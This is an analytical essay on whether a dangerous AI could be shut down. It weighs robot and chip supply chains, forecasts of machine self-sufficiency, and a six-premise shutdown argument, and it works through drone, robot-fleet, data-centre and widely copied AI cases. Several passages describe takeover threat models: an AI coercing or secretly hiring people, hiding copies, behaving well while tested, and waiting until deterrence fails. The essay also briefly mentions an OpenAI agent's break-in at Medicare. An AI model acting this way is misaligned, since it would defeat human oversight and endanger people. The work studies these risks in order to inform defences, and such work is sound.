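China accounted for 59% of the industrial robots installed in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics expects worldwide installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The federation (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

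Humanoids could matter most for upkeep because they can in principle use tools and climb stairs built for people. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). Adding 2025 production gives roughly 35,000 to 38,000 humanoids in 18 months. Many went to laboratories and schools, but TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses had reached 70% of shipments. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes groups of humanoids on production lines for electronics and car parts.

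Robot factories still need people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. The factory staff estimate may be too low. At the staffing level that the American company Agility plans for its own humanoid factory, the same floor space would need nearly 800,000 people, though larger factories should need fewer people for their size. Neither staffing figure includes the miners, power workers and parts makers who supply the factories.

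Parts are another constraint. A humanoid needs precision gears, called reducers, at its main joints, and in 2025 the world made only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to them. Suppliers can expand production fairly easily because it needs no clean rooms. Small drones depend less on large plants. Production of FPV drones for the war in Ukraine began in small workshops and passed 2 million a year. Such an industry still depends on human labour, but cutting off its supplies would involve many more businesses.

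Few companies can make advanced chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, Cotra called the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC the bottleneck for making AI chips, even though companies such as Google design their own. Lee imagined everyone in the chip industry disappearing while their machines and textbooks remained. He thought restarting the plants could take decades, because thousands of workers have knowledge of particular machines that is hard to write down. This concentration makes it easier to cut off the supply of new chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep working.

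RAND has warned that a hostile AI might be able to take control of millions of existing robots very quickly through a software update. The update would not give those robots physical abilities they lack, so a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, still could not repair a power station.

### When machines might maintain their own industry

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Its robots would have to repair power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new data centres. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. She expects companies to automate physical work and research at the same time, and AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Companies would also have a strong financial reason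 to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers.

Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. He doubts that robot hands are close to human ones, and he worries even more about reliability, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not much use even if its software is good. Cotra thinks control software is the bigger obstacle, in which case better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful.

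Other forecasts assume that robots are already capable. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and therefore control robots. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the economy built robots and chips to replace workers and reinvested everything it could, its output would double about once a year. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because few autonomous factories exist, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

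Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also estimates about a year. One of its methods starts from 2022, when US manufacturing produced value equal to about half its physical capital. At that pace, factories could pay for a copy of themselves in roughly two years, and Forethought expects round-the-clock work and AI management to shorten this. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting this method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

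*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a much later date by assuming that physical work requires vastly more computing power than thinking does. In its illustrative example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The second figure comes from

t = ln(10³⁰ / 10²²) / 0.2

where 10²² is the computing power available at the start, 10³⁰ is the amount needed, and 0.2 is the yearly growth rate. If computing power doubled every year instead, the same gap would close in about 27 years. The example is therefore better evidence that physical work could lag far behind than that it will take 92 years.

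Fast growth is also possible without self-sufficiency. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone released from the other tasks could help with that one. He uses this to argue that a few tasks that still needed people would not prevent explosive growth. But if those tasks were essential, the enlarged economy would stop without the people who did them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the point when robots outnumber people from the point when robot production matches conventional production. Both could come before robots could operate without human help.

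Humanoid robot shipments are already outpacing some forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China that year. According to TechNode, Chinese makers shipped around 18,500 worldwide in the first six months. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that output would nearly double, but worldwide shipments in the first half were nearly four times those of a year earlier.

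Lee himself has erred in the other direction. Six years before the debate, he wrote that pavement delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because repairs cost too much for such a low-margin business. He also noted that Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, but the remaining 1% took an unpredictable number of years. Forecasters have recently underestimated how many humanoids companies would ship, but shipments are weak evidence of whether a robot can work for a year without a technician, which is what matters for upkeep.

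### Getting people to do the work

An AI that depends on people may still be able to control them. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects, and many have governed by fear. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire workers. Cotra adds that AIs could manipulate or threaten people into building what they need, perhaps in secret, and might rule the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

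Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees. If 20 million were enough and anyone could do the work, an AI could keep its workforce even if 99.75% of the world's 8 billion people refused. But not everyone can do the work, and scarce skills give people much more power over an AI than their numbers do. For example, if a chip plant needed 5,000 specialists and only 6,000 existed, the refusal of 1,001 would stop it.

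AI could weaken that power by telling unskilled workers what to do. Lee thinks people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doesn't think people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. Forethought expects such a stage before fully automatic factories, and thinks it could raise physical output about tenfold.

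The main reply is that people who work for an AI can quit, sabotage it or report it, and authorities can freeze the accounts that pay them. A large workforce would be especially hard to keep secret. If each helper independently had a 0.1% chance of exposing the scheme, 1,000 helpers would have a 37% chance of keeping it secret, and 10,000 would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This reply is strong while an AI needs millions of knowing helpers, but much weaker if most helpers think they work for an ordinary company, or if the AI rules openly and punishes anyone who refuses. Cotra worries most about the point at which an AI would need only a few thousand people.

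Governments could try to keep their power over autonomous machines by requiring that people hold essential jobs at power stations and chip plants. Binder doubts this would last, because the work would move to whichever country allowed full automation, and that country would soon be much richer. Cotra warns that there may also be a long period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining workers are replaceable. The surest test would be to send those workers home and see what stopped, but a company that depended on them would have little reason to try.

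## The shutdown assumption in AI risk arguments, premise by premise

Withholding upkeep would stop an AI slowly. People who argue that somebody could always stop a dangerous AI usually mean something faster, such as cutting its power or bombing its data centre. Sceptics and people who fear AI both make this argument, but about different systems, and they would act at different times.

### Who relies on force and who rejects it

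Sceptics rarely spell the argument out. Trump didn't explain his "little gear". The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) gives the common version: an AI is just a computer system that people designed, so if it starts malfunctioning, "can't we just turn it off?" The article calls this reasoning tempting, then turns to the far more drastic options that Vermeer examined.

Lawmakers have adopted a milder version of this assumption. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires mechanisms for safely deactivating the AI systems it covers, but call the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable. The requirement also doesn't cover what to do if deactivation fails.

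Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes force for a different purpose, to enforce limits on AI training. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (TIME, 2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Governments would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he argued, the countries in the agreement should be willing to bomb the cluster. He later clarified that they should do so even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation, though he opposed using nuclear weapons first. His precedent was Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

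Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it was finished, and Yudkowsky likewise wants to destroy a data centre before it produces a dangerous AI. He expects everyone on Earth to die soon after somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI. He therefore believes that bombs can prevent a superhuman AI from being built but could not stop one that already exists. These beliefs are consistent, so his call for air strikes is not evidence that he accepts the sceptics' argument.

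Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejected the argument in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he accepts that the power to unplug servers would make life harder for AIs that were trying to overthrow humanity, but he takes little comfort from it. His main reason is how many AIs there could be. He supposes that training an AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing effort that went into training could then run copies for

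10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total, or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky concedes that people could drastically reduce this number by attacking the few places where most of the servers were. He thinks the AIs would avoid provoking such an attack until they had somewhere safe to operate. But he assumes from the start that the AIs would cooperate against humanity, and he calls his detailed scenarios speculative. The essay is about whether such a population could survive, and leaves aside whether one will ever exist.

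The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's doubts about shutdown concern timing. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he compares a power-seeking AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. Unlike a plane crash, which does limited harm, a virus becomes harder to contain as it spreads, and an AI that could copy itself and gain power might too. The comparison allows that an AI could be stopped early, when force would be most likely to work.

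### The argument in full

Written out, the sceptics' argument has six premises:

1. People notice the danger in time.
2. Someone is able and willing to act.
3. They can find the machines or computers involved.
4. They can reach enough of them.
5. The attack disables the ones it reaches.
6. Whatever remains cannot recover.

If all six premises are true, people can stop the AI by force. The premises follow the steps of the takedown chain, but the word "enough" in the fourth allows for attacks that leave something running. How much is enough depends on the AI. It means every copy if one surviving copy could cause a catastrophe, but if the AI needs 100,000 chips to do serious harm, it means leaving fewer than 100,000. So people who agree about what bombs do can still disagree about whether bombing would work.

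Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise fails, and for what kind of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki hold pessimists to a similar standard. They write that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't support the whole sequence, and that anyone predicting extinction must explain why attempts to intervene would fail.

### Noticing in time

An AI might behave well whenever people are checking. Carlsmith observes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could try to look safer than it is, which planes and nuclear plants never do, dangerous as they can be. If the AI were better at deceiving its testers than they were at catching it, good test results would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

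He quotes an account of a much simpler case. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how quickly simulated organisms copied themselves, so his program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test. Ofria then varied the test so that they could not easily recognise it, and they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed. These organisms could not plan. The test selected for whatever passed it, and developers who discard every AI that fails a safety test could run into the same problem.

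A sceptic can reply that the AI must eventually do something harmful, and that large physical projects are hard to hide. Carlsmith also allows that people may get better at detecting bad behaviour. But a late discovery might not leave enough time to respond. Karnofsky compares the situation to a civil war, which has some warning signs but starts quickly once people see a chance of winning.

This premise holds best for machines whose normal behaviour is simple, such as a drone that is supposed to follow a route. It is much weaker for software agents that do varied work on the internet. OpenAI, for example, took 54 days to record its agent's break-in at Medicare.

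### Being able and willing to act

The people in charge may have strong reasons to keep a dangerous AI running. Carlsmith lists profit, power, prestige and the fear that a competitor will get ahead. He adds that an AI could be profitable for some time before it misbehaved, so managers who suspected a problem might be tempted to wait. Karnofsky describes a later stage where AIs control a site with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

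Carlsmith also gives the best reply, that the incentives for caution are strong too. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. An AI that threatened everyone would also threaten the people deciding whether to stop it, and their families. This should make them act once they believe in the danger, but it does little to convince them that the danger is real. OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue in June because they had misjudged an alarm, and nothing suggests they were indifferent to the harm.

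The premise is therefore most likely to hold when the danger is obvious and the owner loses little by stopping the machine, and least likely when the evidence is ambiguous and a whole economy depends on the system. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, every group wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could do it.

### Finding the computers or machines

Karnofsky expects that AIs could persuade, pay or threaten some people into helping them. Those people could own property and rent servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary businesses. Software is also harder to search for than a missile launcher because copying it removes nothing from the original location.

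A sceptic can reply that powerful AI needs a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide. Yudkowsky's plan to track every chip would help a search considerably if governments started it early, because inspectors could compare the sales records with the chips they found. Suppose manufacturers had sold 10 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them. The missing 10,000 would be too few to run a dangerous AI that needed 100,000 chips, but more than enough for one that needed 1,000.

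People can probably find an AI that runs only on a large cluster of the newest chips, but they are much less likely to find every copy of one that can run on a few ordinary computers. Better algorithms could allow an AI that once needed a large cluster to run on ordinary computers, which is presumably why Yudkowsky wanted his proposed cap on computing power to fall over time.

### Reaching enough of them

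A government may know where an AI's computers are and still be unable to destroy them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He is criticising the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, but a government that wanted to bomb a rogue AI abroad would face the same difficulty.

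The difficulty is mostly political. A government can stop an AI on its own territory without missiles by sending engineers to disconnect the building. If the United States and China both believed that an AI threatened them, each could shut down its own data centres. Mazarr's objection, which is strong when one nuclear power has to attack another, is weak when the two cooperate.

The attackers also have to know how much destruction is enough, and a high percentage can be misleading. If an attack destroyed 99% of the computers running Karnofsky's 300 million copies, the surviving 1% could still run about 3 million, which by his comparison is more than all the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The attack would succeed only if those copies could not achieve their purposes without the rest.

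The premise holds for large, fixed computers in countries whose governments want to stop the AI, but it is less reliable for machines that move. Ukraine stopped 55% of Russia's jet drones in the first month for which it published a rate.

### Disabling what the attack reaches

Sceptics have the most evidence for this premise. Iran's drones and the fires they started disabled Amazon data centres for months, and a missile or bomb will wreck almost any robot it hits.

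The main objection is that owners can bury or shield important computers, as Iran buried its centrifuges at Fordow. But attackers may be able to cut off a buried computer's electricity or cooling instead. Computers in a bunker with its own power supply would take longer to stop, and attackers might not know for months whether they had succeeded.

This premise is true of nearly all drones, robots and data centres in use today. It depends very little on how intelligent the AI is, because no program can run on a destroyed chip.

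### Preventing a recovery

An AI could recover from a single stored copy. Karnofsky borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", to describe a world with plenty of computing power and few AIs using it. In that world, one escaped copy would have room to multiply. People might limit AI use as a precaution and thereby leave a rogue AI more idle computers and fewer competitors.

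Some harm also continues after the AI is stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki note that once other people or systems have acted on a harmful output, stopping the source may prevent further damage but does not undo the earlier consequences. For example, a factory that had already begun making dangerous machines on an AI's instructions might carry on after the AI was gone.

A stored copy of an AI does nothing until a computer runs it. To become powerful again, the AI would need chips, electricity and money, and for now it would also need people to maintain the equipment. After a serious attack, governments would be watching for all of these. This is a good reason to expect a slow recovery, but the argument weakens as robots take over the maintenance, and it fails if somebody deliberately helps the AI.

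A machine with no copies cannot recover from being destroyed. The same is true of an AI model if every copy was in the buildings the attackers destroyed, but they would have trouble proving that there were no copies elsewhere.

### Do physical limits bind a superintelligence?

Some people think that a superintelligence would make all six premises false, perhaps in ways that nobody can list beforehand. Yudkowsky compares a fight against one to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". *Option control* describes a strong form of this view, the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, roughly enough power to defeat everyone else. If this is true, people with bombs would lose unless they had a superintelligence on their side.

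In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject this fatalism and propose that people can build useful defences on limits that bind any intelligence. These limits come from how hard some calculations are, how much anyone can learn from incomplete information, and how quickly anyone can change things in the physical world. Their paper draws on earlier RAND work such as *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Edward Geist and others.

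In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, which an AI called AIvan tries to read. Against increasingly capable versions of AIvan, the defenders move the key offline, shield the equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and switch to codes designed to resist quantum computers. Their last measure is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob use only once. Each letter of the key says how far to shift one letter of the message through the alphabet. Five intercepted letters contain no information about which of the 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) possible five-letter messages Alice sent, because each message fits some key and every key is equally likely. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't help AIvan work out the message from the intercepted letters.

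An AI could still steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt risks exposure, so defenders can require several people to approve an important action. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of three people independently, it would persuade all three 0.8% of the time. If the same argument or threat worked on all of them, the chance could stay close to 20%. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to make every attack slow, resource-intensive and likely to attract attention, which would give people time to respond, but they do not promise perfect security.

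Critics can point out that human attackers have already beaten some of these defences. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, even though the plant's control computers had no internet connection. A one-time pad is unbreakable in theory, but attackers may be able to get the keys through the staff who handle them.

A separate criticism is that the limits on intelligence may be too far above human ability to matter. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* assumes that a computer needs 1,000 consecutive operations to reproduce the effect of one signal from a brain cell, which it describes as very generous to the brain. Even then, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, the half-hour that OpenAI gives its staff to assess an alarm would equal about seven months of thought. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective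 Physical Limits?* argues that the brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner that physics allows, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution produced the brain by blind search.

Both points are persuasive about thinking but less so about building. An AI that plans a factory in a second still has to wait for the concrete to set. Thinking fast would help an AI most with hacking and persuasion, and least with replacing destroyed chips.

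AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until even an arbitrarily intelligent mind can't predict important things. If an error doubles every day, a forecaster who measures 1,000 times more precisely gains only about ten more days of useful prediction, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. An AI therefore couldn't plan for everything people might do to stop it, but it could adjust as events unfolded, as people do. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong also objects that an AI can fall well short of omniscience and still have "ample headroom" above humans.

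Mathematical limits also restrict people who want to contain an AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that guaranteed containment is impossible in principle. In a simple version of the argument, suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether running any given program would cause harm. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could determine whether T will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this, so no such checker can exist.

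The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about most programs or one that rejects anything it can't understand. The result is a problem for noticing danger in advance, but it doesn't affect any later step in the argument. Bombing a computer or cutting its power doesn't require predicting what its program would have done.

RAND argues convincingly that a superintelligence would need hardware and energy, and could not undo the destruction of a chip by thought alone. But the laws of physics do not guarantee that people will notice the danger, agree to act and find the copies. Those steps depend on what people know and decide.

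### Four test cases

The argument works for some machines but not others. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, each made on the assumption that the earlier premises hold.

| Premise | One misbehaving drone | A compromised fleet of civilian robots | An AI confined to a few data centres | A widely copied AI with allies and factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time | likely | likely once harm begins | uncertain | doubtful |
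| Someone acts | likely | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
| Found | likely | doubtful | likely | unlikely |
| Enough reached | likely | doubtful | likely if the host country agrees | unlikely |
| Disabled | likely | likely | likely | likely |
| No recovery | likely | uncertain | likely if no copy has left | unlikely |

A single drone is the sceptics' best example. Modern air forces have usually brought down their own stray drones, and a destroyed drone leaves no copy behind. The remaining danger is mostly to people on the ground below.

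A compromised fleet is harder to stop because the dangerous robots look like the harmless ones. Cutting off their electricity would stop most of them within days, but they could do a lot of harm first, and any that went back into service with the same flaw could be compromised again.

The third case depends on the AI being "confined". Suppose an AI runs in three data centres and each strike has an independent 90% chance of success. The attackers destroy all three 73% of the time, or 97% of the time if they can recognise their failures and strike each surviving data centre once more. If there is also a 20% chance that a copy had already left, the chance of eliminating the AI falls to about 78%, and better bombs cannot raise it above 80%. Knowing whether anything has escaped is then more useful than a better weapon. The host government could also disconnect the buildings, which would make bombing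 unnecessary.

In the fourth case, the argument cannot guarantee that people could stop the AI. Vermeer found no reliable technical means of stopping an AI that had already spread around the world, even without assuming that it had factories. However, an AI would probably have to pass through something like the third case first. As Carlsmith's comparison with a virus suggests, weapons that were adequate in one month could be useless a year later. No AI is known to have reached the fourth case, and today's robots still depend on people for repairs and parts.

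### From fragile computers to a stoppable AI

Computers are fragile, and a bucket of water can ruin a server. But this supports only the fifth premise, that an attack disables what it reaches. Concluding from it that an AI running on computers must be easy to stop is a common mistake, because the other five premises need their own evidence.

The mistake is easier to see with books. Anyone can burn a paperback, but governments that have tried to destroy a popular book have often failed because they could not find every copy or stop people from printing more. The fragility of paper would have mattered much more if the book had existed only as a single manuscript in a known library. An AI confined to one building is in much the same position as that manuscript.

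The fact that software can be copied does not show that a particular AI has been copied, though people who worry about AI may assume it does. A very large model may be hard to move secretly, and few computers outside its owner's data centres may be able to run it. Whether copies exist varies from one AI to another, and good security can make them less likely.

### From a few survivors to useless weapons

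Although some machines always get through, destroying the others is pointless only if one survivor is enough to cause the catastrophe. The opposite error is to assume that it is always pointless.

Suppose that 100 machines attack and that a defence stops each one independently 90% of the time. At least one will almost certainly get through, so the defence is nearly worthless if a single machine can do the feared harm. But if the attackers need at least 20 machines to reach the target, they succeed only about 0.2% of the time. Whether 90% is good enough therefore depends on how many machines must get through to do the harm.

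The error is more tempting with AI because people often discuss the extreme case, in which one surviving copy is enough to kill everyone. Less capable AIs could also cause disasters, but many would need large amounts of computing power or large numbers of robots to do it. Destroying most of those resources could prevent the disaster even if the AI survived.

### Buying time

Partial destruction can also delay an AI that it doesn't stop. Suppose that the computing power under an AI's control doubles every d days, and that an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If growth then continues at the same rate, the AI needs

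d × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

days to get back to where it was. Destroying 90% sets it back by 3.3 doublings, and destroying 99% by 6.6. If each doubling takes a month, an attack that destroys 90% gains more than three months. If each takes six hours, it gains about 20 hours. An attack is therefore worth much more against an AI that has to buy chips and build data centres than against one that spreads by taking over computers that already exist.

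The delay could be longer if the attack also removed the means of growth, such as a chip plant or the accounts used to pay for new servers. It could be shorter if the AI had been growing slowly to stay hidden and could speed up once it no longer had a reason to hide.

Yudkowsky thinks the strike on Osirak gained time of this kind, because Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But after the strike Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a data centre could likewise delay one project and drive the next into hiding. The delay is useful only if people use it to do something lasting, such as closing the security holes the AI had used or agreeing on limits with other countries.

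### Threatening an AI or its owners

The threat of destruction can deter people even when it would not destroy everything. A company that expects to lose its data centre for breaking a treaty has a reason to obey it, and governments might deter one another from racing towards superintelligence in the same way. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to say plainly, well in advance, what they would bomb, because he feared that a country which expected them to back down might carry on building and so start a war that neither side wanted.

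*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* discusses kill switches as leverage over an AI with roughly human abilities. In its scenario, the AI has decided that designing a more capable successor is too risky, because it cannot be sure the successor would share its goals. It therefore has to compete with people at its present level of ability. Losing most of its computers would be a serious setback, so the threat of that loss might lead it to bargain rather than fight.

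Threatening an AI is less reliable than threatening a government. People have long experience of what governments value, but they may not know what an AI is trying to achieve or whether it minds losing some of its copies. A threat could also teach an AI to hide its intentions. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well because an early revolt would fail, and their numbers grow in the meantime. Observers could not easily distinguish an AI deterred by the threat from one waiting until the threat no longer worked.
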